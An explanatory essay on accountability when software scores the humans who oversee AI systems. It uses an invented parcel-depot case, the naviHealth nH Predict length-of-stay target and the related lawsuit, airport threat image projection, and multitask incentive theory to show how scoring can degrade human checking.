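# Who answers when AI monitors the people who oversee AI

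## The three layers and what it means to answer for a failure

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns a person to monitor an AI system's operation and output and intervene to reduce the risk of harm. In some warehouses, ride-hailing companies and content moderation firms, software also monitors that person by timing each check, scoring their decisions or filming them at work. Such software is part of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work, or to discipline workers. The arrangement then has three layers, with an AI system at the bottom, a person who checks it in the middle, and software that checks the person on top. When a mistake gets past all three, it is often unclear who has to explain it.

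### An invented case

Imagine a depot that sorts parcels for air freight and has to keep damaged lithium batteries off aircraft because they can catch fire. A camera photographs every parcel, and an AI system uses the photograph and the sender's declaration to label it "clear" or "hold". Dana looks at the photograph and the label, then confirms or reverses the label. A second program records how many seconds she takes and how often her decision matches the AI's label. The company wants her to take six seconds or less per parcel, and it renews contracts partly on the basis of these two numbers.

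One morning the AI labels a parcel "clear" although a swollen battery is making one side bulge. The bulge is barely visible in the photograph. Dana confirms the label after four seconds. Two hours later the parcel catches fire in a loading bay and burns a worker.

| Party | Information it has | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Overseen AI (the labelling system) | The photograph and the declaration | The label it proposes |
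| Overseer (Dana) | The photograph, the label, her own score | The label on this parcel, through an override |
| Monitoring system (the scoring program) | Dana's key presses, her times, the AI's label | Dana's score |
| Deployer (the company) | Totals for parcels, overrides and scores, and single parcels if somebody looks | The AI, the time target, the scoring rule, the staffing |

None of the four looks inside the parcel. The scoring program has no information about batteries. It scores Dana against a reference answer, which is the AI's own label, so her score rises when she confirms a wrong label and falls when she corrects one. The company, but not Dana, could choose a better reference answer, such as the verdict of a second person who opens the parcel.

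### Accountability

"Accountability" often means little more than good conduct. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens, writing about public officials in the European Union, proposed a narrower sense that AI researchers have since adopted. In this sense, accountability is a relationship in which an actor, either a person or an organisation, must explain and justify what it did to a forum, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can question and judge the account, and the actor may face good or bad consequences. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only passing on information, but the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave the penalty to parliament. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies the definition to machine learning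 and adds that people harmed by blameworthy conduct almost always belong to the forum, so a burned worker would be entitled to ask questions.

Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control, which includes orders and financial incentives. So the scoring program controls Dana without holding her to account, because her conduct has consequences but she never gets to say why she reversed a label. Accountability starts if a supervisor reads the score, asks her about it and is open to persuasion. Even then, Dana answers to the company for the seconds she spends, but nobody in the depot asks the company why it chose six.

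### Four senses of "responsible"

People arguing about AI failures tend to switch between different meanings of responsibility. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. An actor has it if its conduct was a cause of the outcome, even a minor one. Conduct counts as a cause if it was a necessary element in some set of conditions that sufficed for the outcome. The AI's wrong label and Dana's key press both meet this test. The time target does too, if a longer look would have revealed the bulge.

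Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. The AI's task is to label parcels. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, because it cannot choose to act otherwise and no legal system treats it as a person. Dana's role is to catch wrong labels. Porter and colleagues want such a role to be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. Dana's role looks weak on the last two points, because she has six seconds to find a bulge and her employer also rewards her for agreeing with the AI.

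Moral responsibility requires control and knowledge. The actor could have done otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow, and blame requires in addition that the actor fell short of some duty or standard of care. Dana could have pressed the other key. Whether she could have seen the bulge in the time she had is much less certain. A manager who set the target knowing that checkers miss bulges at that speed would meet both conditions more easily. (Philosophers dispute whether some AI failures leave nobody who meets them.)

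Legal liability means exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. In a common-law negligence suit, the burned worker would have to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury fell within the scope of the duty. An employer can also be vicariously liable for an employee's negligence, and *What's my role?* (2024) points out that the employer need not have helped cause the harm. So the company might have to pay for a mistake for which Dana was partly to blame morally, or Dana might take the moral blame for the company's target.

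Having to answer for something is also different from being guilty of it. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), a paper on criminal law, uses the example of a driver who hits a parked car. The driver owes the owner an explanation even if the steering failed without warning, and that explanation may remove the blame. Dana likewise has to answer for confirming the label. Her best answer is about the six seconds and the agreement score, and it helps her only if the forum is willing to hear about them.

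### In the loop and on the loop

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by the person's causal role. With a human in the loop, the process yields no decision until that person contributes. With a human on the loop, the process runs by default, and the person can prevent, change or override what it produces. If each parcel waits on the belt until Dana presses a key, she is in the loop. If parcels marked "clear" roll on towards the aircraft and Dana can pull one off, she is on the loop. Baum and Laux argue that these roles differ in kind, whereas an older scale of automation puts them on neighbouring steps, as if the second set-up were only slightly more automated.

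People can be on the loop at different times. Dana, at the moving belt, corrects decisions as they happen. A manager who reads a week's overrides and has the AI retrained corrects later decisions. A safety officer who rules in advance that the AI may never clear a declared battery shapes decisions before the AI makes them.

Baum and Laux place oversight proper on the switch side. They call someone an overseer only if that person is prepared to monitor consciously and to intervene, and is in a position to do so. This is narrower than everyday usage, which covers anyone whose job includes checking an AI. If Dana just confirms every label, she is in the loop but isn't overseeing the AI. One person can also hold both roles, as Dana does in the depot. The belt stops without her key press, so she is part of the process, but the company also relies on her to judge that process from some distance.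 Baum and Laux see a conflict of interest here and a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They suggest adding an independent person at another level who reviews patterns across many decisions.

On their account, an intervention may also target the human in the loop. This is roughly what the supervisor does when acting on the monitoring system's scores. It can affect the depot's safety only later, because a low score may change how Dana works next week but does nothing to the parcel now on the belt.

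### Four conditions for effective oversight

A place in the process is of little use to someone who cannot do anything with it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
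- **Self-control:** the person can decide on any of the available courses of action and follow it through, which takes attention as well as freedom.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests suitable weight.

Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as the first three together, so in their account effectiveness consists of moral responsibility and fitting intentions. This is awkward for deployers, because anything that takes power, knowledge or self-control away from Dana also weakens the case for blaming her.

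A monitoring system can affect all four. Extreme time pressure removes Dana's causal power, for instance if the screen moves to the next parcel before she can reach the override key. Even milder pressure limits what she can know. Some of that knowledge comes from colleagues, and six seconds leave no time to ask the person at the next desk about an odd shape. Banks (2026) argues in an opinion piece, *Humans-around-the-loop*, that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use an AI system, its developers and the people it affects. A pace that exhausts Dana also weakens her self-control. Her intentions can be affected as well. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates, aims that may conflict. An agreement score creates a similar conflict for Dana, because her job is to find the AI's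 errors but her contract depends on agreeing with it.

Monitoring might also help, since Sterz and colleagues expect people who feel accountable to pay more attention and inform themselves better. But they also expect that someone who has to file a report after each override may let wrong outputs stand. Accountability is the only one of their sixteen factors that they mark as able to either improve or worsen the same condition, fitting intentions. These are informed expectations, but the paper did not measure them in monitored workers.

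The deployer can weaken the conditions without any scoring. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 university students. The course used the tutors' feedback to update the assistant only once. Even after researchers redesigned their interface, the tutors could not tell whether their interventions mattered. This is a small sample from one statistics course, but the difficulty seems likely to recur wherever a deployer collects corrections and does little with them. Lack of power may also make people feel they know less. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who did.

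### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compared people who work with automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, a human operator with limited control over it may take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water in the plant's secondary circuit. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, and backup systems started. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Another valve, left closed after a routine test two days earlier, blocked replacement water. Nothing in the control room showed that second valve's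 position. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator tank, so they inferred it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission that investigated the accident described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that it would have been a minor incident without human failures. The operators did make things worse, and Elish does not absolve them, but she objects that the story left out people with at least as much control: the designers of the control room, the managers who kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe, and the regulators who neglected valve maintenance.

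Not every failure produces a crumple zone. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She also notes that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain. An operator seems most likely to become a crumple zone when a failure is publicised quickly and the operator visibly did something, or failed to. Elish's evidence is mostly American press coverage and official reports, so it concerns public perceptions of blame more than legal outcomes.

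A monitoring system would probably make this worse for Dana, because an investigator who starts with the logs would look at her actions first. After the fire, the company has a time-stamped record showing that she looked at the parcel for four seconds and pressed "confirm", but it may have no record of the meeting where managers settled on six seconds.

### How responsibility goes wrong

Suppose the investigator also stops there, and the company dismisses the operator. Her replacement will be exposed to the same blame. Porter and colleagues call the legal version of this a "liability sink": the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue, and people and institutions further up can escape sanction while attention is on that operator.

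A more thorough inquiry runs into a different difficulty. The AI's developers had few photographs of swollen batteries to train on, one manager set the pace, another bought the scoring program and left its default reference answer in place, and Dana confirmed the label. Each can blame the others. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and says a forum can judge the organisation as a single actor, start with the person at the top, pick any member to answer for the whole, or weigh each individual's contribution. Bovens considers the last the most morally adequate, but in the depot it might divide responsibility for the fire into shares so small that no one has much to answer for. Treating the company as the actor avoids that and would also cover duties that nobody held. *What's my role?* lists unassigned, duplicated and uncommunicated responsibilities among the ways roles fail, and perhaps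 no one at the depot had the job of noticing that overrides had fallen almost to zero.

Most swollen batteries never start a fire. If the parcel arrives unharmed, no inquiry opens, and the scoring program has logged a correct decision because Dana agreed with the AI. *Accountability Capture* (2025) applies Bovens's model to record-keeping and treats records as supporting accountability when they help someone give an account to a forum. The depot's logs stay with the company, which has little reason to look into a high agreement score. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party to Bovens's actor and forum, and examines the barriers people face when they demand changes to harmful systems. The aircraft's crew belong to that public, and they have no way to find out what was in the hold.

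## How software scores the people who check AI

The depot's scoring program records Dana's seconds per parcel and how often she agrees with the AI. Other monitoring systems also record pauses, count output, plant test cases or film the overseer's face. An employer could reasonably want all of this information, but each measure can give a good overseer a bad score.

### Handling time, idle time and quotas

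Handling time is the average time an overseer takes per item. The software starts a clock when an item appears on the screen, stops it when the overseer presses a key, and divides the total time by the number of items. Amazon calls this number "takt" and also ranks its reviewers of warehouse footage against one another. An average above the target may lead to coaching, a warning or, in the depot, the end of a contract. The average doesn't measure what the overseer did with the time. Suppose Dana spends sixty seconds on one odd parcel. To get back to an average of six seconds, she has to check the next 54 parcels in five seconds each, even if she was right to be suspicious.

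Idle time is time when a person is logged in but gives the computer no input. The software usually ignores pauses below a threshold, adds up the longer ones and may divide the sum by the length of the shift. It marks the person as away or alerts a supervisor when idle time passes a set limit. If Dana spends three minutes on the phone asking a sender what is in a box, the software records the same thing as if she had gone for coffee.

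A quota is a minimum number of items per hour or shift. It looks like handling time turned upside down, since six seconds per parcel is 600 parcels an hour, or 4,200 in seven working hours. The difference is in who bears the delays. If Dana's screen crashes for half an hour and the quota stays at 4,200, she has to work at about 5.6 seconds per parcel for the rest of the day. Quotas also treat all items as equally hard unless somebody weights them. (Content moderation firms set them for people who review posts.)

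### Accuracy and the reference answer

An accuracy score is the share of an overseer's decisions that match a reference answer, which the employer treats as correct. Companies often score only a sample of decisions because producing reference answers costs money. A low score may lead to retraining or dismissal.

The score is only as good as the reference answer. A senior auditor may decide the sampled cases again, or several colleagues may decide the same case, with the majority's answer counted as correct. The software may instead produce an agreement score by comparing the overseer's answers with those of the AI they oversee, which takes almost no extra work because the AI has already answered every case.

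If three colleagues are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. But colleagues who all have six seconds per photograph will probably miss the same faint bulges, so their errors are far from independent. If one person does see the bulge, she gets a mark against her for disagreeing with the majority.

In this invented example, every decision is yes or no, and each party's errors are independent unless one copies another. The AI is right on 80% of the items in the queue, and a careful overseer is right on 97%. A second overseer approves whatever the AI proposes, so is also right on 80%. The company can score the two overseers by how often they agree with the AI or by how often they agree with an auditor who is right 95% of the time.

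If the overseer is right with probability *q* and the reference answer with probability *r*, they match when both are right or both are wrong:

expected score = *qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)

A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so two wrong answers match. The careful overseer agrees with the AI at a rate of 0.97 × 0.80 + 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.782, and with the auditor at a rate of 0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.923.

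| Overseer | Truly right | Score against the AI | Score against the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 97% | 78.2% | 92.3% |
| Approves everything | 80% | 100% | 77% |
| Perfect | 100% | 80% | 95% |

The worst overseer, who approves everything, ranks first on the agreement score with 100%. The formula does not apply to that score, because this overseer makes exactly the AI's errors. Overseers who judge independently can score at most 80%, and they can exceed that only by copying the AI.

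The auditor ranks overseers in the right order, but it is wrong in about one case in twenty. An overseer who never makes a mistake will therefore agree with it only about 95% of the time, and will fail if the company demands 98%. Over a long run, an overseer can beat 95% only by learning to make the auditor's mistakes.

An auditor who sees the AI's label before deciding is a worse judge. Suppose the auditor is still right 95% of the time, but every error now comes from accepting a wrong AI label. The careful overseer still scores 92.3%, while the one who approves everything rises from 77% to 85%.

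Scoring overseers gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI is right on 99% of items, the overseer who approves everything scores 94.1% against the original, independent auditor, while the careful one stays at 92.3%. This ranking is accurate in a sense, because the careful overseer now introduces more errors than she removes. But a single accuracy figure doesn't show that she catches nearly all of the AI's errors while the other overseer catches none. To know whether oversight works, a deployer needs to measure both the share of wrong outputs the overseer catches and the share of right outputs the overseer reverses.

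### naviHealth's agreement target

The clearest documented agreement target comes from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare benefits. Medicare is the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. When a member leaves hospital to recover in a nursing home, the plan pays only while the member meets Medicare's coverage rules. naviHealth manages these stays for several insurers. Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, bought it in 2020. The trade outlet Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that the company renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024.

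naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. It then estimates how long the patient will need to stay, sometimes to a tenth of a day. Case managers, most of them nurses and therapists, run the algorithm, collect the medical records, talk to patients and decide whether to press for more days. They are the overseers here, because they can see when a patient does not fit the prediction.

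Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT obtained internal documents about how naviHealth scored these people, and published them in 2023 in articles that the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces. In 2022, naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm had projected. For 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The software computes the figure over all of a manager's patients together:

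variance = (actual days − predicted days) ÷ predicted days

If the algorithm allots ten patients 100 days in total, their combined stays may not exceed 101 days. One patient can stay a week too long if others leave early. The 2023 document also counted "short stays", in which a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention them, so the two targets may not be strictly comparable. Counting short stays presumably also means that a bad outcome can improve the score, because a patient who is predicted to stay 17 days but goes back to hospital after three leaves the manager 14 days to use for others.

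naviHealth measured other things as well. A 2023 presentation listed the average number of patients each manager handled per day, the percentage they spoke to in person, and their monthly results against the 1% target. The managers in it met the target early in the year and drifted above it in the summer.

The prediction is flawed as a reference answer because it reflects how long similar people stayed in the past. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told Ross and Herman that the length of those stays depends on family support and ability to pay as well as on health. Patients who are sicker than their group's average will tend to need more days than the algorithm predicts. naviHealth had published no scientific study of how well nH Predict performs. Several former employees still found the algorithm helpful for understanding what a patient was likely to need, and objected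 only to its use as a deadline.

### What happened to those who missed it

The documents confirm that the target existed, but the evidence about its consequences comes mostly from former employees. Three former case managers told STAT that they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and the only one who gave her name, said that naviHealth put her on a performance plan and fired her in 2023. She said the reasons included both the length-of-stay target and missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so her firing can't be attributed to the target alone. Another case manager described a caseload of 27 patients that had grown to 40 in one recent week.

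UnitedHealth denied that naviHealth "uses or incentivizes employees to use a tool to deny care". The company disputed the purpose and importance of the 1% target, but not that it existed. A spokesperson said the target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures, and that supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed it.

In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and their families go further and allege that UnitedHealth disciplines and fires employees who deviate from the prediction. They cite STAT's reporting for this, so the complaint is not an independent source. When they filed the complaint, UnitedHealth still held the personnel records that could confirm or refute the allegation.

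Lynch also said that her supervisor told her too many of her patients were appealing against denials. An outside contractor decides these appeals for Medicare, and its decision is a better guide to the right answer than the algorithm's prediction, at least for the patients who appeal. A manager could have used reversed denials to find out which predictions were wrong, but the case managers said supervisors treated appeals mainly as a cause of longer stays. naviHealth told STAT that it asks patients why they appeal in order to improve its services.

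### The physicians above the case managers

Case managers could not deny coverage. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a care coordinator may approve care or refer a doubtful case to a physician, called a medical director. Only the medical director can deny care, after reviewing the case individually under Medicare's criteria and without relying on nH Predict. Care coordinators use the algorithm to help set the date of the next review, though the company says they remain responsible for the schedule. In February 2026, naviHealth had about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 medical directors, or roughly sixteen coordinators per director.

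According to this account, the physicians are a second human check, and the 1% target did not apply to them. UnitedHealth has also agreed to produce documents showing that the physicians' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied.

Ross and Herman found signs that the check was weaker than this. In internal messages from 2021, staff complained that physicians had ended payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company did not know of such complaints and trains physicians to read all the documents in a case. In 2019 a naviHealth medical director cited the algorithm's estimate of 16.6 days when asserting that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, no longer met Medicare's criteria. A federal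 judge later found the decision to stop paying "at best, speculative". Walter had a different insurer, and UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, so her case does not establish how UnitedHealth's physicians work.

UnitedHealth argues that the coordinators' targets are irrelevant to denials because coordinators cannot deny coverage. The targets do not show how physicians decide. But coordinators can either approve more days or refer the case to a physician, who may deny them, so pressure against approving could produce more denials even if every physician ignored the algorithm. Former case managers describe an even narrower role, in which they requested extensions and physicians refused most of them.

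### Where the lawsuit stands

The complaint is from *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit that began in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two that survived, breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. In its *Order* (2026) of March 9, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined post-acute care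 coordinators, including medical directors. The court rejected the argument that coordinators' records were irrelevant. It also ordered the company to produce documents from its internal AI Review Board about nH Predict, but not the algorithm's source code. It left the central dispute, whether nH Predict decides coverage, for later.

The court has not since ruled on that dispute or on whether the case can proceed as a class action. In May 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for the class certification motion and a target of around December 6, 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. These dates may have changed, because on September 1 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines.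 It also let UnitedHealth add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The defence matters because the plaintiffs want compensation for overpaying for their insurance, as they explain in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

The plaintiffs in the lawsuit claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) explains that this is the share of appealed denials that were eventually reversed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the rate for all denials could be much lower. Potter reports that in 2023 patients across Medicare Advantage appealed about 12% of denied requests for advance approval and won more than 80% of those appeals. Appeals therefore overturned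 about a tenth of all these denials, and the denials that patients didn't appeal were never tested.

The other number is UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) cites the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), which reports that the rate rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise followed naviHealth's arrival at UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019. This is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but it doesn't show how much of the rise was due to the algorithm rather than naviHealth's other rules, or how many of the additional denials were wrong.

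### Seeded test items and fake guns

Airport security has a way to score people without relying on anybody's opinion about the right answer. In threat image projection, software inserts the X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener does not know which bags contain a fake. If the screener flags the bag, a message reveals that the threat was artificial. If the screener lets it pass or runs out of time, a message reports the miss. The score is simple:

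detection rate = fake threats caught ÷ fake threats shown

A low rate can lead to more training. The correct answer is certain because the software put the threat there. This is the main advantage over naviHealth's target, which uses the algorithm's estimate in place of the correct length of a stay, which nobody knows in advance.

The method can detect real differences in performance. *Adaptive Computer-Based Training Increases on the Job Performance of X-Ray Screeners* (Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter, 2007) found that screeners who trained on a computer programme caught more projected threats at work. *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (Meuter and Lacherez, 2016) analysed four months of such data from working screeners. Detection was worse in longer shifts with many bags per minute, though these shifts would have looked productive if scored on handling time alone. The decline appeared within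 the first ten minutes of these shifts.

A detection rate still has to be read alongside a false-alarm rate, since a screener who flags every bag catches every fake. Measuring it reliably also takes a lot of data. A screener who catches 90% of fakes in the long run and sees twenty in a month has about a 13% chance of scoring 80% or less that month by bad luck. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend pooling data for this reason. They also recommend allowing for how difficult each image is and using a large library of fakes that represents the threats screeners are supposed to find, since a screener may do well on familiar pistols but miss an unfamiliar bomb.

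Planting fakes may also keep detection higher by making threats appear more often. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports a laboratory experiment in which volunteers looked for tools among pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Real bombs are far rarer than that. Any benefit depends on the fakes looking real. If screeners learn to recognise inserted images, the score measures that skill instead of their ability to detect threats.

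Testing the overseer of an AI takes an additional step. If the depot plants a photograph of a swollen battery and the AI correctly labels it "hold", Dana can pass by agreeing. To test whether she catches the AI's errors, the company has to show her a wrong label, either by collecting cases the AI got wrong or by faking the label. Either way, it will mostly test for kinds of error it already knows about. The company also needs a way to pull back any real parcel it plants if Dana clears it.

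### Attention cameras

An attention camera films the overseer's face. Software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing and how far the eyelids have closed, then compares the results with a threshold, such as two seconds of looking away from the road or the screen. A common measure of drowsiness, PERCLOS, is the percentage of time the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupils. When the threshold is crossed, the software may play a sound or send a clip to a supervisor.

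This can catch someone who is asleep or reading a phone, which an accuracy score would reveal only after something went wrong. It can also misfire when a person wears sunglasses or looks away for a good reason, such as checking a mirror or a second screen. A more serious limit is that people can look at something without noticing it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of them did not report it, and eye tracking showed that most of those twenty had looked straight at it. An attention camera would have recorded these radiologists, who were concentrating on the nodules, as attentive.

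## What scoring does to the quality of checking

An inaccurate score does little harm until someone acts on it. Once a contract depends on the score, the people being scored have a reason to work differently. If a depot rewards speed, even a conscientious overseer like Dana may check less.

### Why effort follows the measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out the economic theory of this problem. They consider an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them well. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and writing. For an overseer, speed is easy to measure and care is not. The argument then runs as follows:

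1. Speed and care draw on the same attention, so more effort on one makes effort on the other more tiring.
2. Up to a point people work willingly without a bonus, and within that limit they will divide their effort however the employer asks.
3. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate for measured output. The rate can apply only to speed, because nothing records care.
4. With any rate above zero, a minute of speed earns money and a minute of care earns none, so the worker moves all effort to speed.
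5. If the work is worthless without care, the employer does best to set the rate at zero and pay a fixed wage.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a homeowner who hires a builder and can measure lateness but not attention to detail. They also derive the best rate, *α*, for a worker who puts some effort into both tasks:

*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) ÷ (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value to the employer of a little more speed and a little more care. *C*₁₂ is how much effort on one task makes further effort on the other harder, while *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes tiring by itself. The worker's dislike of risk is *r*, and *σ*² is the noise in the measure. *C*₁₂ is positive when the tasks compete, which lowers the best rate, sometimes below zero. It is negative when they help each other, and rewarding the measured task then also increases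 effort on the unmeasured one.

So the result is not a general argument against measurement. Practice at recognising ordinary parcels might make Dana both faster and more accurate. But beyond a certain pace, she can only go faster by spending less time looking. She also presumably cares whether an aircraft catches fire, so her effort, unlike the builder's, need not fall to zero.

### The depot in numbers

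Suppose Dana's chance of catching a wrong label after looking for *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−*t*/10), so the early seconds help most. The AI gets 5% of its labels wrong, and an auditor rechecks a random 2% of her parcels.

| Seconds per parcel | Catch rate | Wrong labels caught per 100 parcels | Catches the auditor sees | Time for 100 parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45% | 2.26 | 0.05 | 600 seconds |
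| 13 | 73% | 3.64 | 0.07 | 1,300 seconds |

When Dana slows down, she catches about 1.4 more errors per 100 parcels and takes 700 seconds longer. All of that time counts against her, but the auditor credits her on average with about 0.03 of an error. The company gains one catch for every eight and a half minutes of her extra time, while she has to spend about seven extra hours to get credit for one.

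Six seconds isn't necessarily too short. Thirteen seconds per parcel takes more than twice the staff, so the right pace depends on what a catch is worth. If the company values a catch at *V* seconds of checking time, its net gain per parcel is

0.05*V*(1 − e^(−*t*/10)) − *t*

and this is highest at *t* = 10 ln(*V*/200). Six seconds is the best pace if a catch is worth about six minutes of Dana's time, and thirteen if it is worth about twelve. If keeping a damaged battery off an aircraft is worth even an hour of her time, she should look for 29 seconds.

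Now suppose the company scores Dana by its own values. It gives her twelve minutes' credit for each catch the auditor sees and deducts one second for each second she spends. The auditor sees one catch in fifty, so a catch adds about fifteen seconds to her score on average. Looking at the parcel raises her score only if *V* is above 200 seconds, so she would get her best score by confirming every label without looking.

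The company could multiply the credit by fifty to make up for the parcels that aren't audited. But if Dana spends thirteen seconds on each parcel for seven hours, the auditor would recheck only about 39 of them, and about two of those would have wrong labels. Her income would then depend heavily on luck, which is the risk that *σ*² represents in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula. More audits or seeded test items would reduce that risk.

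### Evidence from monitored work

A field experiment, *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, comes close to a direct test. The researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored the quality of their work, but not their punctuality. Monitoring improved quality only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, but it made the students substantially less punctual whatever the penalty. It did not affect theft, and 10% of participants stole. The loss of punctuality fits the multitask theory under harsh penalties. Under mild penalties, students had little to gain by shifting effort, so resentment is a better explanation. The researchers also favour this explanation, arguing that workers retaliate when an employer distrusts them.

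Most other studies compare monitored with unmonitored people on a single outcome. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people. Monitored people did slightly better at their main tasks, with a correlation of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.19) across 26 studies, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in performance between people. The correlation was 0.20 when the stated purpose of monitoring was safety or record-keeping, and 0.08 when it was to appraise performance. Monitoring without a stated purpose had no detectable benefit. These gains are uncertain, because the version the team later published found no evidence that monitoring improves performance.

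*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) also found almost no correlation between monitoring and performance. Across 32 samples, the correlation was −0.01, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.03.

An average effect of zero could hide workers who became faster but sloppier. Siegel and colleagues estimated the effects on quantity and quality separately and got −0.01 for each. This is some evidence against a general decline in quality, but the interval for quality runs from −0.12 to 0.10, so a modest loss or gain is still possible. They also did not separate out jobs where the employer rewarded only quantity, which is where quality should suffer according to the multitask theory. Performance in their data usually meant speed or correct entries in an experiment, or ratings of call-centre agents, none of which is very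 close to catching an AI's mistakes.

The harms to workers are clearer. Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had correlations of 0.11 with stress and −0.10 with job satisfaction. The correlation with stress was 0.16 in field studies and absent in laboratory studies, perhaps because a laboratory session doesn't affect anyone's job. Ravid and colleagues also found more stress among monitored people (0.19), and the size of this difference did not vary detectably with the purpose of the monitoring. No study in their set measured stress when the purpose was training, so a company can't cite their analysis to show that "monitoring for development" is harmless.

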